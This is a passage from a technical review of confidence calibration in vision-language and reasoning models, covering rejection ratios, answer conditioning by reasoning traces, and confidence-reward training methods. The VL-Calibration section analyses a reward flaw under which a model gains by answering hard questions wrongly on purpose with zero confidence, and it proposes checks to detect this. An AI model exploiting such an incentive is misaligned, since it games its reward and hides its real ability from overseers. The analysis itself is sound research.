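The main measure in the study is the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which scores discrimination. Suppose a user discards a model's answers one at a time, starting with the least confident. If confidence is informative, the wrong answers go first and the error rate falls quickly. A plot of the error rate against the share of answers discarded is called a rejection curve, and the ratio is

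$$\text{PRR} = \frac{AR_{\text{unc}}}{AR_{\text{orc}}}.$$

Here $AR_{\text{unc}}$ is the area between the model's curve and the curve for discarding at random, and $AR_{\text{orc}}$ is the same area for a perfect ranking. A PRR of 1 means every wrong answer is discarded before any right one, and a PRR of 0 means the ranking is no better than chance. A negative PRR means wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

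In the version in Malinin and Gales's *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), an oracle corrects each rejected answer, and the ratio equals 2 × AUROC − 1. Other versions weight the curve differently. For example, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) uses only the first half, because users rarely want to discard more than half of the answers. Ratios from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

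The values in Welch and colleagues' study don't follow the simple formula, but their tables also include a score called AUGRC. This is the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all levels of acceptance. If a share $e$ of the answers are wrong,

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}),$$

so AUROC can be recovered from AUGRC and accuracy.

### Opposite effects on two signals

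The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The last three columns are prediction rejection ratios.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Answer probability | P(True) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Instruct, direct answer | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.345 |
| MathVista | Instruct, prompted to reason | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.684 |
| MathVista | Thinking | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.291 | 0.767 |
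| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Instruct, direct answer | 38.1% | 0.450 | 0.380 | 0.107 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Instruct, prompted to reason | 46.0% | 0.123 | 0.409 | 0.434 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Thinking | 56.6% | 0.357 | 0.112 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | Instruct, direct answer | 55.9% | 0.525 | 0.465 | 0.436 |
| OK-VQA | Instruct, prompted to reason | 52.1% | 0.241 | 0.441 | 0.478 |
| OK-VQA | Thinking | 56.0% | 0.110 | 0.190 | 0.502 |
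| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Instruct, direct answer | 79.3% | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.525 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Instruct, prompted to reason | 76.2% | 0.231 | 0.314 | 0.264 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Thinking | 77.2% | 0.120 | 0.538 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, the Thinking model was 17 points more accurate than the Instruct model answering directly, but its answer probability no longer helped find errors. The AUROC of answer probability fell from about 0.67 to 0.46, while that of agreement rose from about 0.64 to 0.88.

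Prompting for reasoning lowered the ratio for answer probability in all 16 combinations of the four instruction-tuned models and four datasets. Higher accuracy cannot explain this drop. With reasoning, InternVL3-9B was slightly less accurate on MathVista (62.6% against 63.7%), yet its ratio fell from 0.747 to 0.153 and its ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

Agreement also had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) with reasoning than without it in all 16 combinations. Answer probability was the best calibrated of the three signals in 13 combinations without reasoning, while agreement was the best calibrated in 13 with reasoning.

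### Why the answer becomes predictable

Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to *implicit answer conditioning*. In one of their examples, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. Before any reasoning, the model assigns "3" a moderate probability. The trace then starts to favour 3, and later sentences build on earlier ones. By the end, the trace strongly implies "3", so the model assigns it a high probability. That probability measures how well "3" follows from the trace, which may be wrong.

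The same account explains why agreement holds up. The probability of an answer $a$ to an input $x$ is an average over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

$$P(a\mid x) = \sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r).$$

In the earlier example of the unreadable dials, suppose that 60% of the model's traces conclude A, 40% conclude B, and the final answer matches the trace's conclusion with 99% probability. Any single response then has 99% confidence, but ten samples would split about six to four, which is close to the true uncertainty. The answer token's probability is $P(a\mid x,r)$ for one trace, whereas agreement among samples estimates the sum over all traces. Yaldiz and colleagues also found, by swapping traces in text models, that the decision token copies the trace.

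Without a reasoning trace, repeated samples vary little. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers agreed with the majority answer about 91% of the time, as estimated from its accuracy and ECE, although only 38.5% of the majority answers were correct. With reasoning, agreement fell to about 82% and accuracy rose to 48%.

Several measurements fit this mechanism. On MathVista, the probability of the final answer rose during the written reasoning by nearly the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. This alone would not make confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, since adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the order unchanged. For the ranking to get worse, the original differences in confidence must also be lost, which is likely when every probability is close to 100% and small differences in wording decide which is highest.

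Longer traces went with lower confidence, so length does not explain the higher confidence. How often the trace mentioned the final answer mattered more. More mentions went with higher answer probability, even among wrong answers, but had almost no relation to agreement or P(True). In an extreme version, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, on 200 MathVista questions. After a single round, it gave its answers a probability of nearly 100% without becoming more accurate.

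Models often settle on an answer well before the reasoning trace ends. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) scored the options at five points along the traces of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that in 33.8% of its errors, the model had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint. In text models, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that a single sentence usually commits the model to its answer. That sentence came 13–23% of the way through the trace for one Gemma model and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b.

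Longer reasoning delays the point at which a model settles on an answer but doesn't necessarily correct a mistake. According to *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct committed to its correct answers after 1.3 steps on average, while the Thinking version took 4.8 steps to converge. In both models, later steps mostly reinforced the current answer. In some errors, the model misread a diagram and then reasoned consistently from that misreading.

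### Hiding the answer in the trace

Mentions of the answer in a trace could correlate with confidence because easy questions produce both. Welch and colleagues therefore edited the traces of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, replacing every exact occurrence of the predicted answer with a mask. They left the final answer unchanged and recomputed its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens. The table gives the ratio for answer probability on questions where the trace contained the answer.

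| Dataset | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| MathVista | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer restored nearly all of the AUROC lost with reasoning. AUROC, recovered as before, was about 0.56 with the full trace and 0.71 with the answer masked, the same as without reasoning. In most other comparisons, reasoning also changes which questions the model gets wrong. This one avoids that problem because the three versions of the trace have identical answers and accuracy.

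The MathVista result is much weaker. Masking the answer did better than masking random tokens, but AUROC stayed at about 0.53. A calculation such as "12 ÷ 4 =" can determine its result without stating it, so masking the result leaves most of the conditioning in place. If the answer is 3, the mask may also hide a 3 that the calculation needs. The experiment shows that explicit mentions of the answer inflate confidence in short factual answers, but the mechanism is less certain for mathematics.

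### Where the pattern breaks

Agreement got worse on pet breeds, where its ratio fell in all four prompted models and in the Thinking model. It rose in all 12 combinations of a prompted model and a non-pet dataset. Naming a breed may depend on one visual impression, so if every trace starts from the same misperception, the samples will agree on the same wrong breed.

Work on text models suggests that repeated errors are a wider problem. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the thinking mode of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on and off without changing the weights. For each problem with $n$ wrong answers, of which $n_a$ were the particular answer $a$, Althoubi computed the chance that two of them match:

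$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If there are four wrong answers, three of them "12" and one "15", $C$ is 0.5. Thinking raised the average $C$ in all ten combinations of model size and dataset, for example from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8B model on a set of 500 math problems. Agreement was also slightly worse at detecting errors with thinking on, with an AUROC of 0.805 for the 8B model on the other four datasets, compared with 0.869 with thinking off.

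This seems to contradict the VLM results, probably because the two studies compare different things. The VLMs without reasoning wrote only an answer, while the text models with thinking off apparently still wrote out their working, since their response lengths varied enough to predict correctness. Most of the gain in agreement may therefore come from writing some reasoning, with little or no gain from writing more. The VLM figures are consistent with this. Outside pet breeds, the Thinking model improved on the prompted Instruct model's agreement ratio by only 0.02 to 0.08.

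P(True)'s ratio improved with prompted reasoning on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision, but it was lower in the Thinking model than in the direct-answer model on all four datasets. One possible reason is that the models reasoned again before answering "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" then depends on a second reasoning trace that already supports one verdict, and the Thinking model's traces are much longer. Nobody has tested this by making the Thinking model give its verdict without reasoning first.

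### Signals inside the reasoning trace

If the answer token no longer carries information about errors, the tokens before it may still carry some. Singal (2026) tested this in *When Thinking Hurts* using the entropy of next-token probabilities. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and its Thinking version answered 1,000 yes/no questions from the POPE benchmark about whether a named object was in a photograph. Among the "yes" answers, the entropy of the answer tokens separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.899 in the Instruct model and 0.492 in the Thinking model.

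Part of this drop may come from missing answers. The Thinking model gave no clear "yes" or "no" on 22% of the questions, including 31% of those where the object was absent and a "yes" would have been wrong. Many doubtful cases were therefore left out of the comparison, and only 34 wrong "yes" answers remained.

The reasoning trace did contain some information about errors. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors among all the Thinking model's clear answers. HallusionBench has questions about visual illusions, edited images and charts.

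| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 0.554 | 0.602 |
| Average entropy of the trace | 0.636 | 0.768 |
| Length of the trace | 0.686 | 0.630 |

On a more varied set of 300 image questions, trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.595 for answer entropy. The gap was widest for free-form answers (0.733 against 0.467).

Singal's highest figure for trace entropy, 0.786, comes from pooling the "yes" answers on POPE and HallusionBench, and exceeds the figure for either benchmark alone (0.647 and 0.764). HallusionBench questions produce more errors and longer traces, so a signal can score higher on the pooled answers just by distinguishing the two benchmarks. That gain reflects how often the model succeeds on each kind of question, and gives little information about whether an individual answer is correct.

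The signals in the trace also don't make up for the confidence information lost from the answer. Discarding unclear answers and those with the longest traces raised the Thinking model's accuracy on POPE from 71.0% to 93.8%, with 62.7% of questions still answered. The Instruct model, filtered by answer entropy, reached 96.7% on 63.0% of questions without generating a trace.

The collapse did not occur in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. The model wrote a trace for almost every POPE question, yet its answer entropy had an AUROC of 0.716, close to the 0.759 of its trace entropy. A third model, InternVL3-8B, reasoned on only half of the questions and made too few errors on those for a useful comparison.

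In text models, how uncertainty changes along the trace is also informative. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, trained small classifiers on features such as how steeply uncertainty falls. On grade-school mathematics, the best AUROC was 0.807, and the first 300 tokens alone gave 0.801. Results on logic puzzles were less consistent, with some models near chance. The signal was about as strong in Llama 3.1 as in models trained specifically to reason, so it doesn't seem to depend on reinforcement learning.

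### How much of the effect comes from reinforcement learning

Comparing Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both models were trained with it and they were also fine-tuned on different examples.

Prompting the Instruct model to reason in writing changes its text but not its weights. This accounts for 81% of the drop in the answer-probability ratio between the Instruct and Thinking models on pet breeds, 68% on OK-VQA and 51% on MathVista. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the prompted model did worse than the Thinking model. The rest of the drop could come from training or from the Thinking model's longer traces, which averaged about 1,370 tokens on MathVista, compared with 170 for the prompted model.

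The prompted Instruct model's earlier reinforcement learning might have made it copy its conclusions more faithfully. But results from older text models suggest that reasoning can worsen calibration without such training. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, asked seven models exam questions with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the probability of the chosen option more when that option was wrong than when it was right. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, reasoning raised ECE in all seven models. ECE rose from 0.22 to 0.29 in Mistral-7B, which predates the spread of RLVR, and from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1-8B.

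Reinforcement learning can raise a model's confidence indirectly by teaching it to write reasoning traces that inflate the answer's probability. But researchers who compare a starting checkpoint that answers directly with a trained one that reasons first will mistake this effect of the text for an effect of the reward. To separate the two, they could have each checkpoint score the same answers after its own traces and after the other's. Differences in confidence between traces scored by the same checkpoint would come from the text, and differences between checkpoints scoring after the same trace would come from the weights.

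Other results show that how a model learned to reason matters. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, showed VLMs videos of physical events whose outcome was hidden or unpredictable. Without instructions about abstaining, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking and 34% without it. For Qwen3-VL, the Thinking version declined less often than the Instruct version (29% versus 38%). In about a quarter of the Thinking version's sampled failures, the trace contained expressions of doubt but the final answer was definite.

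Written reasoning may also affect stated confidence differently from answer probability. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that text-only reasoning models stated their confidence with better calibration than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. They attribute this to habits such as backtracking and trying alternatives, and found that non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

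## Experiments that add stated confidence to the reward

Plain RLVR does not reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, so several groups have added the stated confidence to the reward. In text models, this greatly improves calibration and usually makes stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with little loss of accuracy. Results from VLMs suggest similar effects but are less reliable, because some of the published figures contradict each other.

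### RLCR

Most of the VLM methods build on RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues developed for text models. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and then states a confidence $c$. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, with a weight of 1, so a wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

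The experiments started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, so they have the baseline that most before-and-after comparisons lack. One set of models was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some of the supporting passages removed, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. The last three columns average the results on datasets not used in training.

| Training data | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
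|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Pretrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Plain RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Pretrained | 56.1% | 0.56 | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Plain RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

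After plain RLVR on HotpotQA, ECE equalled the error rate and AUROC was 0.50, as expected from a model that always gives 100% confidence. The model was not asked for its confidence during training, so its poor confidence estimates were a side effect of training on answers alone.

RLCR raised AUROC by about 0.2 over plain RLVR and kept accuracy within a point of RLVR's. On unfamiliar datasets, the HotpotQA model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21, but its AUROC barely changed. A model that had learned only one success rate per dataset would have an AUROC of 0.5 on each, so RLCR must have taught the HotpotQA model to tend to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones within a dataset. The mathematics model's AUROC fell more, from 0.67 to 0.60.

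Two further results suggest that the stated confidence depends on the answer as well as the question. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote. On HotpotQA, the confidences in different answers to the same question added up to about 100%. If the model had stated 60% regardless of its answer, two different answers would have added up to 120%. On other datasets the sums were above 100%, but closer to it than after plain RLVR.

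The reward improved calibration much more than the request to think about uncertainty did. Asking the plain RLVR model to write the same analysis of its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's responses raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

### DCPO and two independent comparisons

Ma and colleagues' DCPO, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B by 11.8 points on five mathematics benchmarks, about as much as plain GRPO and 4.3 points more than RLCR. ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.128. The higher accuracy accounts for about 0.12 of that fall, so average confidence apparently dropped by about 19 points. Plain GRPO instead raised average confidence, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a set of competition problems.

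Two other groups have since trained Qwen3-8B with both methods. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) report their results in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report theirs in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. The table gives both groups' results on mathematics, which are comparable only within each experiment because the test sets differ.

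| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Starting checkpoint | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 |
| Wang and colleagues | Plain RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 |
| Wang and colleagues | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 |
| Wang and colleagues | DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | Starting checkpoint | 43.9% | 0.644 | 0.472 |
| Fan and colleagues | Plain RLVR | 70.6% | 0.775 | 0.199 |
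| Fan and colleagues | RLCR | 68.2% | 0.831 | 0.159 |
| Fan and colleagues | DCPO | 72.2% | 0.848 | 0.217 |

Both confidence rewards raised AUROC over plain RLVR in both experiments. RLCR lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in one experiment and did not lower it in the other, so the conflict between accuracy and calibration that DCPO is meant to solve seems small and dependent on the set-up. DCPO had the best calibration of the four methods in one experiment but was no better calibrated than plain RLVR in the other.

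### VL-Calibration

RLCR's single number does not separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, therefore train the model to describe the image, reason about it, and then give two scores from 0 to 10, one for the description and one for the reasoning. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, the visual confidence $v$ and the reasoning confidence $r$ give an overall confidence through their harmonic mean:

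$$\Phi = \frac{2vr}{v+r}.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. For example, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6.

Nobody has labelled which descriptions are correct, so the method computes a target for the visual confidence from the model's own probabilities:

1. It masks 80% of the image patches and measures how much the probabilities of the description's tokens change, using the KL divergence. A large change means that the description depends on the image.
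2. It measures the average entropy of those probabilities with the full image. Low entropy means that the model was sure of its wording.
3. It subtracts the logarithm of the entropy from the logarithm of the KL divergence, standardises the result within the training batch, and converts it to a target $u$ between 0 and 1.

With the published weights, and with $z$ again standing for correctness, the reward is

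$$R = z - 2(\Phi - z)^2 - 0.4\,(v - u)^2.$$

A final component, token reweighting, penalizes visually uncertain tokens in the description more and visually certain ones less when a response has a negative advantage.

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models on 12,000 visual reasoning problems and tested them on 13 benchmarks. The table compares their method's averages with those of RLCR, the strongest of the other methods they tried. They show plain GRPO's results only in charts.

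| Model | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | RLCR with two scores | 70.1% | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Two scores and visual target | 71.5% | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Full VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RLCR | 73.1% | 0.670 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Full VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

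RLCR is a safer baseline here than the starting checkpoint, whose published figures contain errors. The 4B checkpoint answered 51.4% of the questions in one geometry set correctly, so overconfidence could give it an ECE of at most 0.486, but the listed value is 0.773.

Asking for two scores did not help by itself. Most of the gain in AUROC came from the visual target. The content of the target seems to matter, beyond any benefit of varied values in stopping the model from writing the same number every time. When the method masked only 20% of the image, which makes the target a poor measure of visual dependence, AUROC was just 0.688. In a separate check on 1,500 image descriptions, the same measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

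The improvement was uneven. On MMMU-Pro, the 4B model's ECE was 0.335, almost the same as RLCR's 0.340, and its confidence was still about 34 points too high.

The method also standardises the target for visual confidence within each batch, so an average description gets a target of about 0.5 whether the model misreads a tenth of the images or half of them. The visual confidence is therefore not a probability that the description is right, and it can pull the overall confidence away from the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose the model will certainly answer correctly, states a reasoning confidence of 1, and has written a description with a target of 0.5. The reward is then highest at a visual confidence of about 0.81, which makes the overall confidence 0.90 instead of 1.

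On hard questions, a model can earn more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The Brier weight is 2, so an honest attempt with less than a 50% chance of success earns a negative reward on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reasoning confidence of zero earns 0. The visual term does not prevent this. Because the overall confidence is a harmonic mean, a reasoning confidence of zero makes it zero whatever the visual confidence is, so the model can still set its visual confidence to match the target. At low confidence, a wrong answer even earns more than a right one. If the overall confidence is 20%, a right answer earns −0.28 and a wrong one −0.08, before the visual term.

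Xiao and colleagues do not discuss this incentive, and their averages show no sign that the models exploited it. The 4B model got fewer than half of the questions right on MathVision and MMMU-Pro, but it was still 4.3 points more accurate on MathVision and 2.2 points more accurate on MMMU-Pro than with RLCR, whose weight of 1 removes the incentive. These averages could hide losses on the hardest questions. In the text experiments of Tan and colleagues, the same weight made accuracy collapse on one mathematics set and barely changed it on another. Sorting the questions by the starting checkpoint's success rate, and counting answers with a reasoning confidence of zero, would reveal any such losses.

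A last experiment removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. Average confidence fell from 93% to 70% in the starting checkpoint, from 94% to 53% after RLCR, and from 83% to 22% after VL-Calibration. This is a large improvement, but removing the image is a weaker test than swapping in another real image that changes the answer, because a missing image is easy to notice.

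### Training on clear and degraded images

The two methods in this group train on pairs of clear and degraded images, so that the model learns to be less confident about the degraded ones. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues first added noise to the important parts of images and found that a VLM's confidence stayed almost constant while its accuracy fell sharply. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on 1,936 questions, each with a clear and a noisy image.

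Their confidence is not a stated number. It is the token-based measure that Li and colleagues used on reasoning traces, averaged over the whole response, and it is high when one candidate dominates at each step. If $C$ is this confidence with the clear image, $C'$ the confidence with the noisy one, and $\tilde C$ a normalised version of $C$, the confidence reward is

$$\alpha\tanh\bigl(\beta(C - C')\bigr) + (2z-1)\,\tilde C.$$

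The first term rewards a drop in confidence when the image gets worse. The second adds $\tilde C$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the second term's expected value is $(2p-1)\tilde C$. This is linear in confidence, so the best policy is to state maximum confidence when the answer is more likely right than wrong and minimum confidence otherwise. The reward therefore trains the model to indicate whether $p is above or below 50%, but not to distinguish 60% from 90%. The same thing happened when Xie and colleagues used GRPO to train a yes/no self-check in text models.

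The 8.8% improvement that Du and colleagues emphasise is for a larger system that, at test time, samples several answers, weights their votes by confidence, and uses a separate expert model to plan, criticise and vote. Majority voting alone raised the untrained model's accuracy on MathVista from 64.7% to 69.8%, so the 8.8% figure is weak evidence of the confidence reward's effect.

Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, work with stated confidence and add two penalties to the reward. The ranking penalty compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question:

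$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.05 - (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr).$$

It disappears once the right answer has at least 5 points more confidence. A learned success rate cannot satisfy it, because that would give both answers the same number. The corruption penalty compares a clear image with a version degraded by noise, blur or similar damage of severity $s$:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; c_{\text{degraded}} - c_{\text{clear}} + m + \alpha s\bigr).$$

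It requires confidence to fall by at least $m + \alpha s$, so the required drop grows with the damage. Both penalties depend only on differences between confidences, so lowering every confidence by 10 points would leave them unchanged. Neither penalty therefore ties confidence to the actual success rate.

The table gives averages over six multiple-choice benchmarks and all levels of damage. The study uses plain GRPO as its baseline. It does not report AUROC, although the ranking penalty is meant to improve discrimination.

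| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plain GRPO | 62.6% | 0.330 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With ranking penalty | 65.6% | 0.340 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With corruption penalty | 62.0% | 0.305 | 0.319 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With both | 63.4% | 0.284 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Plain GRPO | 51.4% | 0.329 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | With both | 58.0% | 0.294 | 0.314 |
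| InternVL3.5-8B | Plain GRPO | 43.8% | 0.359 | 0.386 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | With both | 54.4% | 0.311 | 0.316 |

With both penalties, accuracy rose and ECE fell in all three models. In two of them, calibration improved because accuracy rose. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy rose by 10.6 points but its ECE fell by only 0.048, which implies that its average confidence went up. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B clearly became less confident.

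The ranking penalty alone does not seem to have taught that model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.352, slightly worse than the 0.344 it would have scored by always stating 100% confidence, which makes the Brier score equal to the error rate.

There is also little sign that training made confidence depend on image quality. The average confidence of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with both penalties, again estimated from the sum of accuracy and ECE, is about 91% on clear images and 92% on severely damaged ones. In the other two models, it is less than a point lower on severely damaged images than on clear ones. Training apparently changed confidence by about the same amount on clear and damaged images.

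One reason may be that the damage removed little that the models needed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with plain GRPO was 63.0% accurate with clear images and 61.8% accurate with severely damaged ones. A well-calibrated model should therefore lower its confidence by only about one percentage point, but the corruption penalty targets a fixed drop however much accuracy changes. Image pairs in which the damage hides the detail needed to answer would justify the penalty better and provide a clearer test.

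### SAVOR

Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, use confidence to reduce hallucination, meaning claims about an image that the image does not support. They first fine-tuned two VLMs on 50,000 examples to write a confidence for the whole answer and for individual visual details. They then applied GRPO on about 100,000 questions, with a reward whose main part is

$$z - (c - z)^2 + 0.5\,(E_{\text{previous}} - E),$$

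where $E$ is the ECE within the current group of eight responses and $E_{\text{previous}}$ that of the group before. Smaller terms reward grounded details, short answers, and "I am not sure" on questions that most of the group gets wrong. Ding and colleagues describe confidence as calibrated against the success rate of the group, but in this formula the Brier term compares it with the correctness of each response. The success rate enters only through $E$ and the decision to reward abstention.

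The table gives their results for InternVL3-8B on POPE's hardest yes/no questions about objects. F1 combines missed objects and false alarms into one score.

| Model | F1 | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 82.1 | 0.645 | 0.175 |
| Plain GRPO | 89.2 | 0.588 | 0.272 |
| SAVOR | 91.1 | 0.864 | 0.085 |

Ding and colleagues' figures are inconsistent. If they were correct, they would be the clearest evidence in a VLM that plain GRPO reduces discrimination and a confidence reward restores it. They report that plain GRPO's error rate was 10.8% after discarding the least confident tenth of its answers, so its overall error rate was at most 19.7%. Overconfidence cannot produce an ECE larger than the error rate, yet they list an ECE of 0.272 and describe the model as overconfident. On HallusionBench, one table lists plain GRPO's accuracy as 65.3%, but the error rate in another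 implies it was at least 75.9%.

The ablation has a similar problem. Every response in a group receives the same bonus for a lower $E$, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the bonus cancels and cannot affect training. Yet removing it raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.139. Either the code differs from the published formula, or the increase is due to variation between runs.

At test time, when the model's stated confidence is below 50%, SAVOR crops the most relevant part of the image and asks the model again. Without this step, F1 on all of POPE was 90.5, slightly below plain GRPO's 90.9. The reward therefore did not improve the model's first answers, and the gain came from asking again when confidence was low.

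### Too few confidence values to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes, and most models write very few values at first. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three text models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. The same limit probably applies to these VLM methods.

They show why this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of writing confidence value $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward, $J$ the average reward over all values, and $\eta_i$ the value's logit, the score that the model turns into a probability. Then

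$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

A calibrated confidence value is hard to learn if the model rarely samples it. For example, if an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" with probability 0.99 and "40%" with probability 0.01, the expected gradient towards "40%" under the Brier reward is 0.003. If the model already wrote "40%" with probability 0.2, the gradient would be 0.048, or 16 times as large.

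Wang and colleagues conclude from their training curves that RLCR improves calibration but not discrimination, but in their final results its AUROC on mathematics was 0.824, compared with 0.719 for the starting checkpoint. Of the five confidence rewards they tested, only C3RL ended below the starting checkpoint, at 0.684, although it had raised AUROC in the VLM of Yang and colleagues. The more consistent weakness is that confidence fell too little as problems got harder. RLCR's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

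The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For each question, the starting model generates 50 responses. The confidence target for each response is the average of its own correctness and the success rate on that question. The training set has the same number of examples for each target value, so the model trains on the whole scale. It learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones.

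| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, unfamiliar | AUROC, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.681 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.728 | 0.173 |

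The warm-up improved both confidence scores for all five rewards, on mathematics and on unfamiliar general questions, but only in combination with the reinforcement learning that followed. By itself, it lowered AUROC on the unfamiliar questions from 0.657 at the starting checkpoint to 0.612.

Damani and colleagues had also tried a warm-up before RLCR, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. CalibSFT may have avoided this loss because its examples come from the model itself. But half of each CalibSFT target is the question's success rate, so some of its gain could come from estimating difficulty better, not from assessing individual answers better.

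### Reading confidence from the output distribution

Stated confidence remains coarse even after training with a confidence reward. Fan and colleagues measured this with the effective number of values, $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of answers with confidence $v$. A model that states three values with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% has about 2.2 effective values. The effective number was below ten after plain GRPO, RLCR and DCPO, and right and wrong answers often shared a value.

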